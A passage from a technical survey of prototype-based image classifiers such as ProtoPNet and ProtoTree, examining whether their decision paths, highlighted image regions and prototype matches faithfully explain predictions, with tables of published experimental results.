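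A path also gives little information about what would change the prediction. Izza and colleagues distinguish abductive explanations, which give reasons for the predicted class, from contrastive ones, which identify what would have to be different for the model to predict another class. A person can get a contrastive explanation from a ProtoTree by comparing the paths to two leaves, but it describes differences in the tree's tests, not the changes to the image that would produce them. Changing "red chest present" to "absent" would require moving every patch within 0.693 of the prototype beyond that distance. The path doesn't show whether a change of colour, texture or lighting would do this. In a path for a tree swallow, Nauta and colleagues themselves couldn't tell whether one match came from the white chest or from a curved branch. Any change to the pixels also goes through the backbone,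 so it may alter several distances at once and send the photograph to an unexpected leaf.

The backbone is the largest gap in the guarantee. Nobody has read its millions of learned numbers, and the bottleneck limits how much information the backbone passes on but not what kind. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 cases, which is enough to name any of 200 species. In principle, the backbone could identify the bird by some unknown method and then produce patches that give the answers leading to that species' leaf. The path would still determine the class, but the named parts would play no role in identifying the bird. There is no evidence that trained ProtoTrees work this way, but the architecture doesn't prevent it.

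### What the projection theorem proves

Projection changes the prototypes after they have been trained, so it could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. Their theorem applies to a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly before projection. For each prototype, let d be the distance to the photograph's nearest latent patch, and choose a number δ between 0 and 1. The conditions are:

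- The nearest patch to each prototype stays the same after projection.
- Each prototype of the correct class moves by at most (√(1 + δ) − 1) × d, and its d is at most √(1 − δ).
- Each prototype of another class moves by at most θ × d − √ε. Here θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ), and ε is the small constant from the similarity formula.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
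- The final weights are 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 between a prototype and any other class.

Projection can then lower the correct class's score, or raise any other class's score, by at most

Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

If the correct class led by at least 2Δ before projection, it still wins afterwards.

With δ at 0.21, for example, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 10% of its distance from the nearest patch. For a close match, with a squared distance of 0.0014, that is only about 0.004. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is 7.7, so the correct class must lead by about 15.5 points.

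No choice of δ brings the required lead below about 13.9 points, however little the prototypes move. This is a limitation of the proof, since the similarity score is a continuous function of distance and a small enough move barely changes it. A bigger problem is that the theorem requires the weights between prototypes and other classes to be 0, but at the first projection they are still −0.5, so it doesn't strictly cover the network that Chen and colleagues train. The theorem explains why projection tends to be harmless, but confirming this for a particular network requires measuring its accuracy before and after projection.

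In a greedy ProtoTree, a photograph keeps its path if, at every node along the path, its distance to the prototype differs from the cut-off by more than the prototype moved. The prototypes moved very little on CUB, so nearly all photographs should keep their paths.

Neither argument depends on what the pictures show, and the nearest training patch could show a wing, a twig or a patch of sky. In *Birds look like cars*, a bird classifier whose prototypes came from photographs of cars reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for one whose prototypes came from birds. We therefore can't tell from a network keeping its accuracy whether its pictures make sense as reasons. They do so only under a further assumption, which the architecture does not enforce. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) states this assumption as an equivalence: the network rates two patches as similar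 exactly when they look similar to a person.

### How many matches are enough?

ProtoPNet has no decision path, so its users usually see a short list of the highest similarity scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, tested whether such a list determines the class. They looked for abductive latent explanations, which are sets of facts about the scores that are *sufficient*, meaning that every photograph that fits those facts receives the same class. An explanation is minimal if removing any fact would break this guarantee.

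Their example is a small network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The last two columns give the similarity scores for two photographs.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
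| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

In both photographs, the best match is the royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. An explanation that shows only the best match would be the same for both, even though the network classifies the first bird as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor.

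To find a sufficient set, the program adds matches to a list, starting with the highest score. Each new match limits the unlisted scores, since none can be higher than the lowest listed score. For each rival class, the program then gives the unlisted prototypes the scores within this limit that would most help that rival. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is sufficient.

For photograph 1, the top two matches are enough to establish the answer. Once the list includes the neck patch, which scores 3, no unlisted score can exceed 3, so the royal penguin wins by at least 95 to 81. The neck patch is a part of the other species, and its low score is what rules out a different answer, but a list of the parts that support the royal penguin would leave it out.

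Soria and colleagues ran this search on ProtoPNets trained with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of top matches that a sufficient list needs.

| Images | Prototypes | Matches needed, correct predictions | Matches needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 2,000 | 217 | 352 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12 | 141 |
| Oxford Pets (cats and dogs) | 370 | 68 | 123 |
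| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 194 | 526 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 37 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 868 | 941 |
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 9 | no errors in the sample |

A list of ten is too short on average for everything except digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations in ProtoPNet's original form are misleading for these networks. That conclusion is too strong for cars, because with an average of 12, many photographs could need ten or fewer. For birds, the average is so far above ten that a list of ten can't usually be sufficient in this sense.

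The test is also stricter than real photographs require. It allows hundreds of unlisted prototypes to take their most damaging scores at once, which may be impossible for any real photograph. A shorter list might therefore be enough in practice, but proving it would require knowing which combinations of scores the backbone can produce.

Geometry rules out some impossible combinations of distances. If a patch is 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 0.5 from another, the patch must be between 0.4 and 0.6 from the second prototype. Soria and colleagues used this to build sufficient sets from distances between single patches and prototypes. For correct predictions on CUB, such a set needed 671 of the 98,000 distances on average. For wrong predictions, it needed all 98,000. They suggest that an unusually large set could indicate an unreliable prediction. A narrow lead over the second-placed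 class might indicate much the same thing with far less computation.

Other designs need fewer matches. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and compared five networks on CUB. ProtoPNet needed 314 top matches on average, more than in the earlier study, which shows how much the number depends on the particular trained network. A version whose prototypes are probability distributions needed 95, ProtoPool needed 67, TesNet, which uses cosine similarity, needed 58, and PIP-Net needed 18.

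PIP-Net's structure helps in two ways. Few of its prototypes have any weight for a given class, so listing those few gives the predicted class's exact score. And because no prototype's score can exceed 1, the unlisted prototypes can add only a limited amount to a rival class's score. On Oxford Pets, starting from the predicted class's own prototypes reduced the average set from 131 facts to 30. Soria and colleagues write that PIP-Net has the smallest sets on all three data sets they tested, but their figures for TesNet on Oxford Pets work out at about 16 of 370 prototypes, which is fewer than for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's sets on CUB average 18 with a standard deviation of 38, so some photographs must need far longer lists.

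Neither study included a prototype tree, but a greedy ProtoTree provides a sufficient set without any search. On CUB, the results of about eight tests are enough to determine the class, compared with exact scores for 18 matches in PIP-Net and more than 200 in ProtoPNet. This is the clearest formal advantage of a tree over a weighted sum, although some of those eight results will only show that a prototype is absent.

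A short list of top matches can accurately show the strongest similarities. But it misleads users who take it as the full reason for the prediction, because another photograph could have the same list and get a different label.

The table separates what the designs guarantee from what only an experiment can establish.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed path determines the class | Guaranteed by design for a greedy hard tree, and for an ensemble of them if all paths are shown; to be tested for a soft tree | A soft tree also uses the leaves that are not on the path |
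| A short list of top matches determines the class | To be tested for each photograph | Unlisted scores can favour another class |
| Projection leaves the prediction unchanged | Guaranteed under the theorem's conditions; otherwise to be tested | Trained networks may not meet the conditions |
| The picture shows the evidence | To be tested | The highlighted rectangle may not cover the pixels that produced the match |
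| The match has the meaning a person gives it | To be tested | The backbone defines similarity, and nothing ties it to human judgement |
| The explanation helps a user | To be tested | This depends on the person and the task as well as the network |

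## Do the highlighted image regions show what the network used?

A prototype network compares latent patches, so its designers need a rule for which pixels of a photograph to show people for each match. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both rely on the assumption that a latent patch describes the part of the photograph at the same position in the grid. With a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and a 7 by 7 grid, each patch would then represent a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the photograph.

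A prototype's similarity map is a grid of its 49 similarity scores. Both programs enlarge this map and use it to cut out a rectangle of the image. ProtoPNet's rectangle contains the highest 5% of the enlarged values. ProtoTree's software first sets every score except the highest to zero, so its rectangle always surrounds the patch nearest the prototype. Neither method accounts for how the backbone produced the patches.

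A latent patch's receptive field may cover the whole photograph, not just its own square. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) note in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, use a tiny network to prove that the enlarged map can highlight the wrong place. The network has two layers, and each filter copies the value from one step up and to the left. The input is a 3 by 3 pixel picture with only the top left pixel lit. The first layer moves that value to the centre. The second layer shrinks the grid to 2 by 2 and moves the value to the bottom right. The enlarged map therefore highlights the bottom right of the picture, which is blank. Trained filters are unlikely to shift everything in one direction, so only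 experiments can show how often real networks have this problem.

### Tracing a match back to its pixels

Producing a better picture requires tracing the match back through the backbone. One way is to apply an ordinary saliency method to a similarity score instead of a class score. SmoothGrad takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel and averages it over several noisy copies of the photograph. Xu-Darme and colleagues multiply the result by the pixel's value, a version known as SmoothGrad times input.

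Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, designed a method especially for prototypes, called prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). It treats the similarity score as a fixed amount of relevance to divide among the pixels. All of it goes first to the best-matching latent patch. The program then divides it among the numbers in that patch, and those closest to the prototype's numbers get the most:

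share of number c = (1 / squared difference at c) ÷ (the sum of this fraction over all the numbers)

Suppose the score is 6 and the patch has only two numbers, whose squared differences from the prototype are 0.01 and 0.05. The method splits the score in proportion to the reciprocals of these squared differences, 100 and 20, so the first number receives 5 and the second receives 1.

The relevance then moves back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 5 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive 3.75, 1.25 and 0. Because relevance can follow any route through the backbone, a PRP map can highlight separate areas for one match, unlike the enlarged map of a single patch.

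### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a highlighted region contains the pixels the network used, deleting them should weaken the match. Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened the pixels that each method ranked most important, 0.1% of the photograph at a time, up to 2%. After each step, they measured the similarity at the original grid position as a share of its original value, and they averaged these shares. An average of 1 means the deleted pixels had no effect, and an average near 0 means they accounted for nearly the whole match.

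In one example from the longer version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), deleting the pixels chosen by the built-in method hardly changed the similarity. Deleting the 1% of the photograph chosen by SmoothGrad times input reduced the similarity to 2% of its original value, and deleting the 0.5% chosen by PRP had the same effect.

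Each cell in the table gives two averages, the first for prototypes in their training photographs and the second for matching patches in test photographs.

| Model | Built-in method | PRP | SmoothGrad times input | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
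| ProtoPNet, cropped birds (ResNet-50) | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds (VGG-19) | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, cars (ResNet-50) | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.94 |

For ProtoTree, the built-in method is barely better than choosing pixels at random. Random black dots have almost no effect on the tree, so PRP can't be doing well only because scattered dots confuse the network. The regions ProtoPNet highlights in bird photographs are much better than random, probably because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph and is hard to miss.

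The table is less useful for comparing ProtoTree with ProtoPNet, because the same change in distance lowers their similarity scores by different amounts. If deleting some pixels moves a patch from a distance of 0 to 0.1, ProtoPNet's score falls by half, from 9.21 to 4.61, while ProtoTree's falls by at most 10%. This also affects another of Xu-Darme and colleagues' findings. With PRP, they had to delete about 7% of the photograph before a ProtoTree prototype lost 80% of its similarity, but less than 2% for a ProtoPNet prototype with the same backbone. They suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes cover larger areas because many species share them, but some of the difference probably comes from the similarity formulas.

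### Are background prototypes really about the background?

CUB includes an outline of the bird in every photograph, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could also check whether the highlighted pixels lie on the bird. They took the top 2% of pixels and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird.

| Model | Patches | Built-in method | PRP | SmoothGrad times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
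| ProtoTree | Prototypes | 35.4% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| ProtoTree | Test photographs | 51.9% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | Prototypes | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | Test photographs | 8.8% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19) | Prototypes | 15.4% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19) | Test photographs | 23.3% | 16.6% | 19.9% |

More than a third of the tree's prototypes and half of its matches seem to be about the background with the built-in method, but only one prototype does with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the built-in pictures create a false sense of bias.

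However, a patch can easily pass the overlap test by chance. If a bird fills a fifth of a photograph, about 20% of randomly scattered pixels would land on it, well above the 5% threshold. The low figures for PRP therefore mean little without the deletion test, in which its pixels clearly mattered more than random ones. A patch can also pass with most of its pixels on the background. In one of Xu-Darme and colleagues' examples, the built-in pictures suggest that a ProtoTree is comparing branches, but the better maps show that it also uses the bird.

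This matters for the node that separates the grey catbird from the black tern, where the picture shows a green leaf. Nauta and colleagues write that such pictures are "not necessarily an error in our visualization" and take them as evidence that a ProtoTree can reveal biases it has learned. They interpret the patch of sky in the nuthatch's path the same way. They also suggest that a person could replace unwanted prototypes with hand-picked patches.

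Given the deletion and overlap tests, the node may respond partly or wholly to the bird beside the leaf, and the rectangle may be in the wrong place. If so, replacing the prototype would remove a useful test without correcting any bias. The bias could still be real, given the terns' usual surroundings. Xu-Darme and colleagues trained their own trees, so their figures don't show what this node responds to. Painting over the leaf or the bird and measuring the change would help to find out, as with ViT-NeT's grass matches.

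Researchers still often assume that such pictures show what the network used. Elhadri and colleagues attribute the background prototypes of early models to biases in the data, although they list misplaced pictures as a separate problem. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) criticises a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone because its heat maps mostly highlight areas outside the object. Both claims may be true of the networks, but a map of similarity scores isn't enough to establish them.

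### When the picture hides a real bias

The built-in pictures can also hide a network's bias. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on traffic signs after adding a small yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training set. The network recognised 100% of stop signs with the square and only 6.5% of those without it, so it had learned to rely on the square. Yet none of the built-in pictures for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted it.

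The pictures for two of the prototypes came closest, so Gautam and colleagues removed those two. Accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6%, as one would expect if these prototypes were responsible. But when they retrained the final weights without changing the other prototypes, accuracy rose again to 88.8%, so the remaining prototypes must also have contained information about the square.

A second network was trained on signs of which only half had the square. The built-in pictures again linked two prototypes to the square, but removing those prototypes left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. The PRP maps showed relevance on the square for all ten prototypes, though more strongly for some than for others.

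Gautam and colleagues also simulated an attack. They put the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained network recognised only 1.0% of stop signs that had the square. According to the built-in pictures, one speed-limit prototype had learned the square. Removing that prototype raised accuracy to 6.5%, but retraining lowered it to 2.5%. These removal experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of maps, because they show that a repair based on the built-in pictures fails.

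PRP can still help with the repair. Since nearly every prototype had learned the square, Gautam and colleagues instead looked for the altered training photographs by grouping photographs with similar PRP maps. The best grouping methods separated altered from clean photographs with over 99% accuracy, both in the attack and in the network with half its signs altered.

A similar bias occurs naturally in a public collection where 15 to 20% of the horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the built-in picture highlights a corner that contains both grass and the watermark, so a user can't tell which mattered, while the PRP map picks out the watermark text.

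### Changing the rest of the photograph

The deletion test checks whether the highlighted pixels matter. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test whether the *other* pixels matter. For each test photograph in CUB, they find the prototype with the strongest match and draw the usual rectangle, this time around the top 10% of the enlarged map. They then alter only the pixels outside it, in 40 small steps, each designed to reduce the match. If the rectangle contained all the evidence, these changes would not affect the match.

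They measure how far the rectangle moves as one minus the ratio of the old and new rectangles' overlap to their combined area. They also measure how much the match's similarity falls and how accurately the network classifies the altered photographs. Each cell in the table gives the result for the standard model, then for the best version of a modified training method.

| Model | Movement of the rectangle | Loss of similarity | Accuracy on altered photographs |
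|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 70.4% → 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 75.8% → 81.5% |

ProtoTree loses little similarity, but its accuracy falls by 12 points from 82.5%, the largest drop of the four. Similarity is hard to compare across models because their formulas differ, so accuracy is the better measure here.

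This is a worst-case test. It shows that pixels outside the rectangle can change the match, but an ordinary photograph doesn't contain alterations designed to do that. With a VGG-16 backbone, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to a smaller receptive field.

The modified training has two parts. The first runs each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. This makes training about 40% slower. The second part covers random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise, which barely slows training. For ProtoPNet, the random rectangles alone reduced the loss of similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. Because they improve accuracy, the rectangles seem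 worth using even if nobody looks at the highlighted regions.

### Sharing a match among all the pixels

Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, keeps ProtoPNet's prototypes but changes how image regions are highlighted. It is based on rules that a map of pixel contributions should satisfy. For example, the contributions should add up to the change in the score, and a pixel with no effect should get zero. ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity map breaks both of these rules.

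Shapley values, an idea from game theory, satisfy them. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that pixel is added, over every possible order of adding the pixels. Suppose a match scores 0 with nothing visible, 4 with only the bird's head, 1 with only the grass and 6 with both. The head adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 4.5. The grass adds 1 or 2, so its value is 1.5, and the two values add up to 6.

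An exact calculation would require running the network on every possible subset of pixels, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation. It treats the missing pixels as random and calculates their average effect, assuming that the features vary independently. The method also needs a slightly altered ProtoPNet, in which Wolf and colleagues drop the logarithm from the similarity score so that each class score is a weighted sum of distances.

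To test the highlighted regions, researchers removed pixels in order of importance from the training photograph behind each prototype, where the distance between patch and prototype is zero. A more negative result means the removals moved the patch further from the prototype.

| Images | Built-in picture | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Stanford Dogs | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

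Wolf and colleagues report this as an improvement by a factor of more than 1,000. The factor is so large mainly because the built-in results are almost zero, meaning that removing the pixels in the built-in order hardly affected the match.

The new maps are harder to read because they show that prototypes use most of the photograph, including much of the background. On the chest X-rays, almost all the built-in pictures of prototypes highlighted the background, while ProtoPFaith highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the heart and spine. Such broad maps are consistent with Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that deleting a small area can destroy a ProtoPNet match, since a match can use the whole photograph and still depend heavily on a few pixels.

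### Highlighted regions in transformers

Attention also lets information from elsewhere in the image reach a patch. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much several transformer models depend on this by encoding each highlighted region alone. On CUB, the accuracy of a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and that of ProtoViT fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, close to guessing. The unfamiliar input could explain part of this drop, but retraining the last layers on isolated regions raised accuracy only to 54.3% and 15.4%, respectively.

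Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced the pixels of a highlighted region with a uniform colour and measured how much of the region's evidence remained. In ProtoPNet, 84% remained. A high figure could partly reflect the score that any patch would receive, but two versions of their own model, IsoPartFormer, provide a control because they share a scoring formula. The version with full attention kept 86% of the evidence, while the version that encodes each part separately kept 6%.

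Information can also leak between parts of the same object, a problem that Aniraj (2026) examines in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. Comparing the highlighted region with the bird's outline can't detect this, because the beak may be highlighted when the evidence came from the wing, and both are inside the outline.

### The last step is post-hoc

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compute similarity scores as part of the prediction, but a separate program draws the pictures afterwards. Replacing that program wouldn't change any prediction. For this reason, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) treats the drawing method as a post-hoc choice, and uses PRP instead of the enlarged map. So a built-in explanation shown as a picture depends on a post-hoc method for its last step, and Rudin's objection applies to that step because some of the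 pictures are wrong and a user can't tell which.

A better method reduces the errors, but the highlighted regions still depend on the method. PRP follows rules that its designers chose, and other reasonable rules highlight different regions. For the same ProtoTree, PRP places 0.5% of the prototypes on the background, while SmoothGrad times input places 8.7% there.

The alternative is to restrict what the network can use. BagNet does this with small receptive fields. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation masks to limit each picture to one part of the object, such as the head. An error in the saliency map can then misplace the evidence only within that part, although this depends on the quality of the masks.

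IsoPartFormer computes each part's score from that part's patches alone. It adds separate scores for pairs of parts to capture relations between them, and the class score is the exact sum of all these terms. On CUB, this reduced accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.9%. The contribution the model assigned to each part also predicted the effect of removing that part much better than in the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with at most 0.34. However, IsoPartFormer assigns patches to parts using transformer features that also depend on the other patches, so the rest of the photograph can still affect where a part begins and ends.

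## Does a match in the network look like a match to a person?

A picture that highlights exactly the right pixels can still mislead, because the network may count two patches as similar for reasons a person can't see. Readers have to assume that patches that match in the network look alike to a person, and vice versa. Hoffmann and colleagues, who describe this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the pictures explain little without it. A reader who sees no resemblance would have to work out what the latent patches have in common, and those patches come from the unreadable backbone.

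ProtoPNet's training enforces neither half, because it rewards any property that a class's patches share, whether or not a person would notice it.

### Changes that people can't see

Hoffmann and colleagues tested both halves on ProtoPNets trained on CUB. For the first half, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere, by making this difference as large as possible:

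average similarity at the new place − average similarity at the old place

No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In one example, the head prototype's best match moved to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, although the predicted species stayed correct.

The researchers chose successful cases for the paper's pictures, but they also counted successes on 200 photographs for each of two backbones. They tried to move each photograph's five best matches and counted a success if at least one moved. They repeated the test after adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training photographs.

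| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training reduces the problem but lowers accuracy by about 20 points. The success rates slightly overstate the attack's effect, because an attack counts as a success if one match in five moves, even to a spot right next to the old one. They don't measure how often a match moves to a clearly different part of the bird.

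As in Sacha and colleagues' test, the noise is a worst case, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks in general are known to be vulnerable to it. Their new finding is that the noise can make the explanation fail without changing the prediction.

The second test is closer to everyday use. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, leaving marks that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed their training photographs and left the rest alone. Something similar could happen by accident if photographs of different classes came from different sources. They then gave the trained networks a compressed and a clean version of the same test photograph. In their examples, the prototype that best matched the compressed version scored far lower on the clean one, and other prototypes often replaced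 it at the top of the list. A reader would therefore get different explanations for two pictures that look the same.

Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs followed the same pattern of compression as the training set, but only 45% to 50% when none were compressed. The networks had probably learned to use compression as a clue to the species. If they still recognised about 80% of the birds in the half left uncompressed in training, they must have recognised only about 9% to 18% in the other half.

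An ordinary classifier could learn the same shortcut. A readable explanation should reveal it, but ProtoPNet's pictures show bird parts next to similar bird parts, with no sign that the network is responding to compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues reduced this problem by compressing each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on clean photographs was then 76% to 78%, at most two points below that of the standard networks. The scores still varied between the two versions, but less than before. Developers can use this remedy only if they already know which invisible difference to remove.

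The mismatch also occurs without noise or compression. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a ProtoTree explanation in which every match scores at least 0.96, although some of the paired patches look unrelated. They also cite a study in which people's similarity ratings clearly differed from the networks'.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

*Birds look like cars* shows that a network's accuracy may have little to do with what its prototypes depict. Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT, whose prototypes consist of several pieces, to classify the birds in CUB. They then replaced every prototype with the most similar piece from photographs in Stanford Cars, and retrained the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB.

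| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-S | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Ti | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the CaiT backbone, car prototypes did as well as prototypes from unfamiliar birds, but the smallest network lost nearly seven points.

In one explanation from the altered DeiT-S network, the main reason for identifying a least auklet is that its eye matches a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches, such as black wings with black car doors or orange feathers with orange paint, make some sense to a person. Baniecki and Biecek warn against trusting even these, because people who look for a resemblance tend to find one.

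Before the final layer was retrained, accuracy fell as more of the prototypes were replaced, so the original weights did depend on the original prototypes. Retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy. A hiker can work out a position from the distances to enough landmarks, whatever the landmarks are. In the same way, 2,000 similarity scores probably describe a bird well enough to identify it, even if the prototypes depict cars, as long as the final layer can learn which scores go with which species.

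In another version, Baniecki and Biecek assigned the car photographs to bird species at random and let ProtoViT's usual projection step choose from them. Accuracy was only 69% to 77%. The car pieces in the table worked better because the search could pick the closest piece from any photograph. This suggests that some car pieces lie fairly close to bird prototypes in the feature space, which is evidence against the first half of the assumption, obtained without using specially designed noise.

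Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", and that they offer no stronger guarantees than ordinary networks for high-stakes decisions. The experiment shows that a network's accuracy is not evidence that its prototype pictures are meaningful. The original bird pictures may still have been meaningful, because training had pulled those prototypes towards patches from their own species. A reader would notice a headlight among pictures of birds, but could much more easily miss a small crop from the wrong bird.

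Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who controls a network's training can make its explanations conceal tampering.

### Finding out what a match depends on

One response is to leave the network alone and tell the reader more about each match. A picture of a white pelican's head doesn't show whether the match depends on the white feathers, the orange beak or the beak's shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measure this by altering one visual property of a photograph at a time. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or the contrast, bend the shapes with a wave pattern, or smooth away the texture. For one photograph and one prototype,

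importance of a property = similarity before the change − similarity after it

They compare the same patch before and after altering the photograph. They then average a prototype's importance scores over all the training photographs, giving more weight to those it matches well. Suppose a prototype has a similarity score of 6 on one photograph and 1 on another, and a change of hue lowers these by 2 and 0.1. Those drops are the importance scores. Their plain average is 1.05, but the weighted average is (6 × 2 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 7, or 1.73. The weighting stops photographs that lack the part from hiding the importance of its colour.

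Some of the results contradict what a person would guess from the pictures. For a prototype that shows red webbed feet, hue matters most by this measurement, though a person might assume that the webbing does. The closest matches from other species confirm that the network was responding to red feet. Hue matters little for another prototype that shows a red eye, which also matches black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican look much the same to a person but depend on different properties.

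These examples are convincing, but the general evidence is weaker. Nauta and colleagues didn't test whether the scores help people. They compared average importance scores from the training and test photographs and reported no significant difference, with p-values below 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A p-value that small would normally indicate a clear difference, so either the printed number or the conclusion must be wrong.

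They also adjusted the strength of each change until all five moved the network's features by the same average distance. If a network largely ignored saturation, they would have had to change saturation more to reach that distance. The scores are therefore better for comparing two prototypes than for deciding whether a network relies more on colour or on shape. They also acknowledge that smoothing the texture may blur shapes a little.

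Showing several examples of each prototype is another way to make its meaning clearer. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this with a modification named ProtoConcepts. Each prototype is a ball in the feature space instead of a single point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so all the training patches inside it represent the prototype equally well, and a reader can look for what they share. The method needs no projection, because the balls already contain real patches.

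Training has to keep the balls small but not empty. One loss term pulls several prototypes of the correct species towards patches in each photograph, and another penalises large radii. When Ma and colleagues added the method to ProtoPool with too small a starting radius, only about 61 of 202 balls contained any patches, and removing the empty ones reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a slightly larger radius, about 188 balls contained patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. In their other comparisons on CUB, accuracy was within about a point of the original design.

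The extra pictures can correct a first impression. A ProtoPNet prototype for the ruby-throated hummingbird shows the male's red throat, the feature a birdwatcher would expect. The ProtoConcepts pictures for the corresponding prototype suggest that it covers the grey head and the transition to the body, and that red isn't essential.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict the network's choices. Participants saw the explanations for a photograph's two most probable species and had to say which one the network had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet; guessing would give 50%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but participants using ProtoConcepts were still wrong more than a third of the time. Elhadri and colleagues point out that the reader still has to work out what the examples have in common.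 Showing more pictures can reveal that they have nothing visible in common, but doesn't solve that problem.

### Training the network to match as people do

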